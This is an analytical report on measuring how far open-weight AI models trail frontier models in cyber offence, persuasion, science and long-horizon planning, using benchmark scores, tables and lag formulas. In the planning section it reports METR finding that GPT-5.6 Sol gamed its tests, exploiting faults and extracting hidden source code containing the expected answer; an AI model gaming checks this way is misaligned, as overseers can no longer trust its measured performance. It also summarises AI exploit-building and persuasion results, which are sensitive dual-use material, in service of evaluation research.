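One of the tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model receives a known flaw and has to build the most powerful exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw) that it can. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones it reaches. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

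Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. All of Kimi K3's score is partial credit, because it achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws. The leading models achieved it on 20 on average. A full success earns all 16 milestones, so 20 full successes are worth 49% of the available credit before any partial credit is added. Judged by average progress, Kimi K3 has moved clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, but judged only by working attacks of the most serious kind, it has not begun to catch up with the leaders.

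On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3 has therefore caught up if systems are judged by their best attempt, though its average is still far behind.

Which of these matters depends on whether an attacker can keep trying. An attacker who succeeds one time in ten needs 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while one who succeeds seven times in ten needs two. Ten attempts are too few to pin down either rate. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed attempt has no consequences. Against a real defender, the first few failures might reveal the attacker, which would hurt a less reliable model more.

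### The lags side by side

The table lists the lags given above and three more, which the next paragraphs explain. Each lag ends at the follower's release date unless the table gives another date.

| Follower | What testers measured | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | CAISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | AISI | 4 months |
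| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | AISI | Nearly 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall, on DeepSeek's chosen tests | CAISI | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall, on CAISI's tests | CAISI | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow cyber tasks | AISI | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32-step network attack | AISI | At least 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months, in October 2026 |
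| Best open models, January to May 2026 | Overall index | Epoch AI | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Open models, early 2026 | Length of cyber tasks | Lyptus Research | 5.7 months |

### Why Epoch's figures seem to disagree with CAISI's

CAISI found GLM-5.2 less far behind in cyber than overall. Epoch AI's figures seem to show the reverse for open models. Epoch put their overall lag at four months, while Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* puts their cyber lag at six to seven. The cyber figure dates from 16 October 2026 and concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced two months after GLM-5.2.

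Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the lag to different end dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on the cyber index. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, scored 165 in April. The frontier therefore passed 160 between 5 March and 7 April. Counting to mid-October gives a lag of 6.3 to 7.4 months, which fits the published figure. Counting only to 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, gives 4.2 to 5.3 months. CAISI and AISI compare release dates, so the shorter range is the better comparison for their figure of four months.

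Epoch's two figures also seem to use different rules for catching up. The four-month overall lag uses the lenient 5% rule, and it rises to six months when Epoch compares best estimates. The cyber lag of six to seven months comes directly from the scores Mantell and Stewart list, which are single best estimates. The overall and cyber lags are therefore about the same when both are based on best estimates.

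The two figures still cover different models and months, and neither is precise. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests. Repeated runs of one test can also give slightly different scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of early July and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks later. A cleaner comparison would place GLM-5.3 on both of Epoch's indexes on the same day, using the same rule for each.

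Tom's Hardware reported that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It was very likely reporting the lag Epoch found in cyber, because Opus 5.5 shares the top score on the cyber index, at 171. If so, the figure is not evidence that the overall gap has widened since May.

An older result suggests that cyber is a weakness. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek V3.1 trailed the best US model most in software engineering and cyber, where the US model solved over 20% more tasks. However, this is a gap in performance rather than a lag in months, and the tests in other domains may have been too easy to show the US model's lead there.

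These results don't show that open models are generally more or less behind in cyber than overall. GLM-5.2 was probably a little less behind in cyber, at least on short tasks. Once the dates and rules match more closely, Epoch's figures are consistent with either a small difference or none.

### When the frontier speeds up

AISI reports that the cyber lag of open models has shrunk. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind, compared with 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same, if open and closed models both improve faster, so a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models have come closer to closed ones in ability.

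Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, compared models with ten professional security experts to estimate each model's time horizon on offensive cyber tasks, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the longest horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had reached about three hours.

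If the leader's horizon is *G* times the follower's and the frontier doubles every *T* months, the lag is

$$L = T \log_2 G$$

Suppose the leader can handle tasks twice as long as the follower can. The follower is 9.8 months behind at the slower pace and 5.7 months behind at the faster pace, though the gap in ability is the same. Lyptus found open models 5.7 months behind, which is exactly one doubling at the faster pace, so their horizon would have been about an hour and a half when the leaders' was three hours.

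The midpoint of AISI's range fell from 8 months to 5.5. The lag would have fallen this much if open and closed models had both advanced about 45% faster while staying the same distance apart in ability. Lyptus's two doubling times differ by more than 45%, although they cover different periods from AISI's. So AISI's lag may have narrowed as much because both kinds of model advanced faster as because the gap in ability shrank. Either way, defenders who use the lag to repair their systems have two and a half months less to do so.

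These estimates also depend heavily on how many tokens testers let a model use. When Lyptus raised the limit from two million tokens to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent pace. If a follower gained as much from a higher limit, it could make up a 5.7-month lag by using five times as many tokens as the leader. But GLM-5.2 stalled on the simulated network, which is a reason to doubt that every model would gain so much.

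### A sudden jump

A sudden improvement at the frontier immediately widens the level gap but doesn't change the follower's time lag, because the date when the leader passed the follower's current score stays the same.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was seven months ahead of the earlier trend on the cyber index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead. AISI also counts the gains from these two models among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen.

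GLM-5.2 came out two months later with a lag of only four to seven months, but it was far below Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, it scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its lag figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps.

Z.ai soon claimed something close to that. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that the company scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, near Mythos Preview's 57%. No one had independently checked Z.ai's score, and its test set-up may differ from CAISI's.

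In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) support the general picture. They tested GLM-5.3 at Anthropic and found that, like Mythos Preview, it is strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has no obvious commercial reason to say that Z.ai has matched its work. But it does have an interest in presenting openly released models as dangerous, and the post mainly argues that they are.

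Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, with further training on longer and more varied tasks. If that is right, two months of extra training more than doubled the ExploitBench score. This one example suggests, but can't establish, that a developer can quickly close much of the gap in one domain without improving the system as much elsewhere. A defender's lag in cyber might then depend a good deal on whether its developers had recently trained it for cyber tasks.

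### Several skills under one name

GLM-5.3 improved more at some tasks than at others. By Z.ai's figures, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly ahead of the 83.8% scored by Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, behind Mythos 5's 78.0%. If CyberGym tests finding flaws, as CNA presents it, then GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding them but was still behind at exploiting them.

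That conclusion is too strong. Epoch AI explains that CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw and asks it to make the program crash, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw from scratch. Epoch also suspects that CyberGym is near its ceiling, which could hide a difference between the two models.

Mythos 5 gained more than GLM-5.3 from extra time on a test of attack development. In two hours, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours, the totals were 130 and 247. AISI's network attack also separated models more than its short tasks did. Lag in cyber may grow with the length of the task, but these are different tests of different models, and one set of results comes from a developer.

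The ranking of leading models also varies between benchmarks within cyber. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview beats GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41% but trails it on CTF-Archive-Diamond by 66% to 71%. Claude Opus 4.8 is within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and 22 points behind it on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

The gap between models is hardest to estimate for finding unknown flaws. According to Epoch AI, no benchmark of this skill on source code still separates the best models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations to search their own software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the rise may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model.

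Other evidence in Epoch's review suggests that weaker models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. The small models might not have found these flaws themselves, since recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large body of code. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked software library, had already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

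A defender would be better off with a system that has a small lag in finding flaws and a large one in exploiting them than the reverse, because it can often repair a flaw without building a working attack. Repairs still need to reach users quickly, since a repair can reveal to an attacker where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Users were exposed until the update arrived, even though the defenders had found and fixed the flaws first.

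Most published cyber lags are a poor guide to how far behind a system is at defence. In June 2026, Epoch's cyber index drew on about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them, including AISI's hacking puzzles and simulated networks, test how well models build exploits. Only one was explicitly about defence, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, in which models turn reports about attackers into rules that detect them. A system that is six months behind on such an index could be much closer, or much further behind, at detecting an intrusion, repairing software or restoring a damaged network.

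## Can lag be measured in persuasion, science and planning?

To measure a lag in months, researchers need the follower's score and a dated record of the leader's scores on the same test. For persuasion, they have careful scores but only a short record. In science, the exams with a long record no longer separate the best models. Unsolved problems do, but there is almost no record of scores on them. Planning has a long record, but the uncertainty in recent scores can equal a year or more of progress.

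### Persuasion: points of opinion

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. They compare the shift with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means the average participant finished 10 points closer to the persuader's side than they otherwise would have.

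*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 AI models. The models ranged from small open-weight ones to the leading models of spring 2025. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. But among models that companies had finished training themselves, there was no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.05), which are both probably much larger. It also moved people more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.62), which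 is probably the same size.

Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence, an instruction anyone can write, gave an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. This difference is larger than the gain from ten times the computing power.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and this predictor chose one. The method raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to the companies' finished models.

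Targeted training therefore seems to help weaker models most, so a follower might close much of its gap in persuasion without catching up in general ability. However, when the small model matched GPT-4o, the predictor choosing its replies was itself a version of GPT-4o. A follower without access to a strong model might gain less.

These scores allow a rough estimate of lag. The newer GPT-4o dates from 27 March 2025, nearly eight months after the version that the specially trained Llama matched. On that day, the Llama would have been nearly eight months behind, or more if some untested model had reached 9 points earlier, but only about three points less persuasive than the newer GPT-4o.

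The margin of error on GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4.5 is wide, at roughly 0.85 points either way, as implied by the reported statistical significance. GPT-4o gained about 0.4 points a month between the two versions, so the margin equals about two months of progress. CAISI's margin for overall capability was equal to about half a month. Halving the margin in a persuasion experiment would take about four times as many conversations, each with a paid participant.

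### How much is a point worth?

An AI trained with a tenth of the leader's computing power might lose 1.6 points from an effect of about 10. That loss looks larger when compared with the differences between human persuaders, which are also only a few points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people, using the same kind of opinion scale.

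| Persuader | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 13 to 14 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

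Only 5 points separate random online workers from coached elite debaters, so 1.6 points is about a third of that gap. The comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues. Still, a follower that trails by a point or two may be noticeably less skilled.

The AI's advantage over people seems to come mostly from how much information it delivers. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. A weaker AI can also write hundreds of words in seconds, so it may keep most of this advantage.

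That last step is an inference. All six AI models in the 2026 experiments were closed, so the results don't show how an open-weight follower would have done. Each conversation also had only one persuader, whereas a defender would care more about what happens when two AIs argue opposite sides to the same person.

An aligned defender might also have a handicap that its capability scores don't show. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally associated with changes of opinion. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An honest system's individual claims may be just as persuasive as a dishonest opponent's, but it could run out of true things to say while the opponent kept making claims.

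In another experiment, Hackenburg and Wagner's team measured persuasion by how much of a £1 bonus each participant chose to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. The experiment tested only one AI model, so it measures that model's persuasiveness but provides no history from which to calculate a lag.

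Among participants who answered a follow-up survey 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An attacker could use the immediate effect to get one vote or signature, but would have to keep reaching the same people to get lasting support. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in mass persuasion, exposure can matter more than how persuasive each message is.

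### Science: exams and unsolved problems

Most science tests score the share of questions a model answers correctly. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI ran each model on GPQA Diamond 16 times under comparable conditions, so researchers can use the scores to calculate a lag by threshold crossing. The analysts also compared lags by category, but they didn't think they had enough data to say much about the differences.

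GPQA Diamond works less well for the newest models because they score near its ceiling. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a sign of this. Among weaker models, questions that took people longer were also harder for the AI. That relationship faded as scores approached the top, possibly because some of the remaining "errors" are mistakes in the answer key.

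Unsolved mathematics problems have the opposite difficulty, because most models can't solve any of them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their difficulty and interest (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

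GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Counting the extra attempts Epoch gave it, Astra solved one of the two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four. If each of the other four models had a 50% chance of solving each problem, the probability that all four would fail at both would be 1 in 256, so Astra's lead on these problems is probably real rather than luck.

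The lag still can't be expressed in months, because every language model before Astra would presumably have scored zero too. The benchmark gives the same score to Claude Fable 5.1, which may have come close to a proof on several problems, as to a model from 2020, which would have had no chance.

A score of zero may also reflect the budget or the format. With larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra solved three more problems, though it succeeded in at most half of its attempts at each. These solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, more than the benchmark allows. Writing a proof in Lean can also be far more work than finding it, so a model could find the right idea and still score zero. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

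Testing later models will extend the benchmark's record, but published solutions will make some of the results unreliable. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. A model trained after that date may have had the solutions in its training data.

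Epoch suggests removing the problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. This makes the comparison of levels fairer, but it makes the lag impossible to measure. The removed problems would include all five that Astra solved. Astra has solved none of the other 51 in Epoch's published attempts, so there would be no date from which to count the new model's lag.

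Research also requires judgement about what is worth doing, and even the leading models failed completely on one test of it. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included open-ended research tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If neither the leader nor the follower can do a task at all, we can't measure the lag between them on it or predict from their scores which will manage it first.

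Exams and proofs also leave out laboratory work. A computer can check a finished proof, but after a model writes a correct laboratory protocol, someone still has to grow the cells or purify the compound. If the defender needed a vaccine against an engineered virus, its lag on written tests might be a poor guide to its lag in producing one.

### Planning: the length of a task

The time horizon, which Lyptus used for cyber tasks, is also the nearest thing to a standard unit for planning. In METR's version, METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

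METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, and that AI agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. A horizon is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

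The curve has the same S-shape as CAISI's formula, with task length standing in for difficulty:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the model's horizon, *t* is the time a person needs and *β* is the slope, which averages about 0.6 on METR's original tasks. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

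As in Lyptus's cyber tests, a system whose time horizon is half the leader's is one doubling behind. The frontier time horizon doubled every 196 days on average from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026), but more recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

METR's horizons also give a lag for an open-weight model. A reader of the 17-benchmark analysis pointed out that METR gave Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, a horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That is a lag of eight to nine months. This estimate may be slightly too long, because METR ran open models through outside hosting companies, which can reduce their performance.

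### Three horizons for one model

The unit becomes much less precise for the strongest models. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When a model solves almost every task, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit.

Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol was another problem. METR (2026) found that Sol exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column below converts the differences into months, assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

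| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Ahead of the first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | – |
| Leave out the cheating attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 11 months |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | More than 18 months |

How cheating is treated therefore makes a bigger difference than most of the lags reported so far. Even the most precise estimate has an interval of three doublings, or a year of progress, and the interval for the middle estimate covers more than three years. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

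The best way to score shortcuts depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that wants working software can't use a program that passes the test without working. An attacker would look for shortcuts, so counting every one as a failure might underestimate what an attacker could do. But a flaw in a test environment may have no equivalent in a real target, so the highest figure, which counts shortcuts as successes, is also hard to trust.

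METR's November update added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can complete now doubles every 3.6 months. The longer tasks should help, although METR notes in the update's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

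AI's time horizon may grow more slowly on everyday work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks and that AI can handle only much shorter ones. He uses OpenAI's internal data, in which the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If Naam is right, lags in real work could be longer than METR's figures imply, because the same ratio between two systems' horizons amounts to more months when the frontier horizon doubles more slowly.

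### Different levels, similar growth

In 2025, METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. On software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through websites and on-screen menus, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

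A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which take nearly two years at four months each. This agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind the intellectual tasks. The comparison is between two abilities at the frontier, so it doesn't measure how far one system trails another.

The lag between two systems depends only on the doubling time and the ratio of their horizons. The table uses METR's approximate doubling times and assumes that horizons double as fast in computer use as in software.

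| Domain | Doubling time | Lag if the follower's horizon is half the leader's | Ratio of horizons if the lag is six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 3 months | 3 months | 4.0 |
| Software | 4 months | 4 months | 2.8 |
| Computer use | 4 months | 4 months | 2.8 |
| Self-driving | 20 months | 20 months | 1.2 |

Equal lags can have very different practical consequences. The leader's horizon might be 100 minutes in software and two minutes in computer use. A follower with half of each would be four months behind in both. The leader could complete many software tasks that the follower couldn't, but neither could do much computer use on its own.

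Half the leader's horizon means a lag of three months in mathematics and 20 in self-driving, purely because progress is slower in self-driving.

METR calls each of these estimates noisy. It had to estimate how long people would take on many of the tasks, and the data on computer use were especially weak. Benchmarks also tend to cover tasks that are cheap to run and easy to score, which are also the easiest for developers to train models on. METR doesn't know whether other domains with short horizons will catch up or stagnate.

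In some domains, task length hardly predicts difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. METR concluded that a time horizon based on video length would mean little. A similar unit for persuasion is hard to imagine, since a longer conversation may make the persuader's job easier. Opinion points, solved problems and task lengths can't be compared directly, but in principle each can be converted into months of lag.

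### Is planning a domain of its own?

METR's tasks test programming and planning together. AISI counts its simulated network attacks as cyber tests, but says they also test whether a model can sustain planning and execution over many steps. In both cases, a low score could come from poor planning or missing technical skill.

If other abilities depend partly on planning, a follower that plans badly should be further behind on long tasks than on short ones in several domains. GLM-5.2 lags further behind on the simulated network than on narrow cyber tasks, which fits this idea, although a missing technical skill could also explain the difference.

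How much a shorter horizon costs the follower depends on why long tasks are hard. METR's curve falls gradually. But METR also mentions another possibility, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, that a long task is a chain of steps and any of them can fail. If every step is equally risky, the chance of success is

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

which halves each time the task grows by one horizon. The table compares a leader with a four-hour horizon and a follower with a two-hour horizon under both curves, using a slope of 0.6 for METR's.

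| Human time needed | METR's curve: leader | METR's curve: follower | Chain of steps: leader | Chain of steps: follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% | 77% | 92% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 65% | 50% | 71% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 23% | 25% | 6% |
| 32 hours | 14% | 8% | 0.4% | 0.002% |

With the same lag of one doubling, the two curves give similar results on a half-hour task. On a 32-hour task, however, the leader is less than twice as likely as the other system to succeed under METR's curve, but 256 times as likely if the task is a chain of steps. A lag that looks harmless on short tests could therefore be serious in a contest that depends on long plans, though the chain model doesn't account for real agents' ability to notice and repair some of their mistakes.

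A lag profile that lists planning alongside cyber, persuasion and science would probably count some weaknesses twice, since poor planning already lowers scores on long cyber tasks. It seems better to report separate lags for short and long tasks within each domain. Persuasion has few tests of long tasks. In a campaign lasting months, an AI would have to decide whom to approach first and when to return to people whose opinions had reverted, neither of which is tested by a 14-minute conversation.

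## When is a single number good enough?

Reporting a separate lag for every domain, and for short and long tasks within each, soon produces a dozen numbers for one pair of systems. Most of these would be unnecessary if the lag were about the same number of months in every domain. The main argument for using a single number is that scores on different tests tend to rise together. But scores can appear to rise together very closely even when the lag between two systems varies a lot by domain.

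### The case for one number

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) applies the methods psychologists use to study human intelligence tests to the scores of 591 AI models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly. For people taking intelligence tests, the average is usually 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor, meaning an underlying ability that would explain why the scores rise together, accounted for 66% of the variation between models, compared with 40 to 50% between people.

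Those scores date from March 2024, and most of the models were small even then. More recent studies find a similar pattern, though some use principal components instead of factors. A principal component is a weighted sum of test scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2025. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used published scores of models from several developers. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers benchmarks in which models act as agents to carry out tasks over many steps. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both took their scores from Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent evidence.

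| Study | Data analysed | Variation captured by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model settings, 12 benchmarks | 74.5% |
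| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 16 combinations of model and harness, 54 benchmarks | 67% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. Zhu's figure, for example, is a share of the variation the tests have in common, and Krakauer's comes from very few models. Still, one dimension captures half or more of the variation in every study.

A single number would be especially useful if it could predict scores that nobody has measured. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues condensed scores on standard benchmarks into a few components and used them to predict performance on other tasks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, extended this idea to 84 models and 133 benchmarks, although they had published scores for only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. When they hid some known scores and predicted them from the rest, describing each model with two numbers worked best.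 One number tracked overall strength, and the other separated domains, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other.

Their final method had a median error of 4.6 percentage points, so half of its errors were larger. That is accurate enough for deciding whether a test is worth running, but it can be a large error when converted into a lag. On WeirdML, one of the benchmarks in Epoch's index, 4.6 points equals about two months of frontier progress near the middle of the scale and four to seven months around a score of 90%, where the curve has flattened.

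Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two components explain over 90% of the variation between models that took the same tests. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few models have taken many of the same tests. For example, one of their four complete sets of scores covers 13 benchmarks but only six models. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two components would explain 40% of the variation even if all five contributed equally.

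### How a shared ability can hide uneven lags

We can write a system's score in domain *d* as a shared part plus a domain-specific part:

$$s_d = a_d\,g + e_d$$

Here *g* is the system's general capability and $a_d$ is how strongly scores in the domain depend on it. The specific part, $e_d$, is how far the system scores above or below what its general capability predicts.

Suppose the leader's general capability rises by $v_g$ points a month while its specific strengths stay the same. Its score in domain *d* then rises by $v_d = a_d v_g$ points a month. The leader's score $L_d$ months ago equals the follower's score now:

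$$a_d\,(g_{\text{leader}} - v_g L_d) + e_{d,\text{leader}} = a_d\,g_{\text{follower}} + e_{d,\text{follower}}$$

Solving for the lag gives

$$L_d = \frac{g_{\text{leader}} - g_{\text{follower}}}{v_g} + \frac{e_{d,\text{leader}} - e_{d,\text{follower}}}{v_d}$$

The general gap adds the same number of months in every domain, and that number is the overall lag. Each domain's lag is longer or shorter than this, depending on the difference in specific strength.

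If the leader gains 15 index points a year, a specific shortfall of 5 points adds four months to the lag. A follower that is six months behind overall would be ten months behind in that domain, but only two months behind in a domain where it had a specific advantage of 5 points. If the leader gains only 5 points a year, the same shortfall adds a year.

The formula is less reliable when a developer focuses a system's training heavily on one domain, as Z.ai seems to have done with GLM-5.3 in cyber. The leader's specific strength then changes over time, and the general gap no longer adds the same number of months in every domain.

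The split of the lag between general capability and a specific weakness also depends on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that modelling assumptions determine the size of a step on Epoch's index, so equal steps may not be equal gains in ability. Stretching the scale in one domain can change the split, but it doesn't change $L_d$ there as long as the scores stay in the same order, because the lag depends only on when the leader passed the follower's score.

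### Why mixing old and new models raises the correlation

Suppose that specific strengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that about two thirds of scores fall within 5 points of what general capability predicts. Comparing one pair of systems in two domains involves four scores, so the difference between the two lags has a standard deviation of 10 points, or eight months of progress at 15 points a year.

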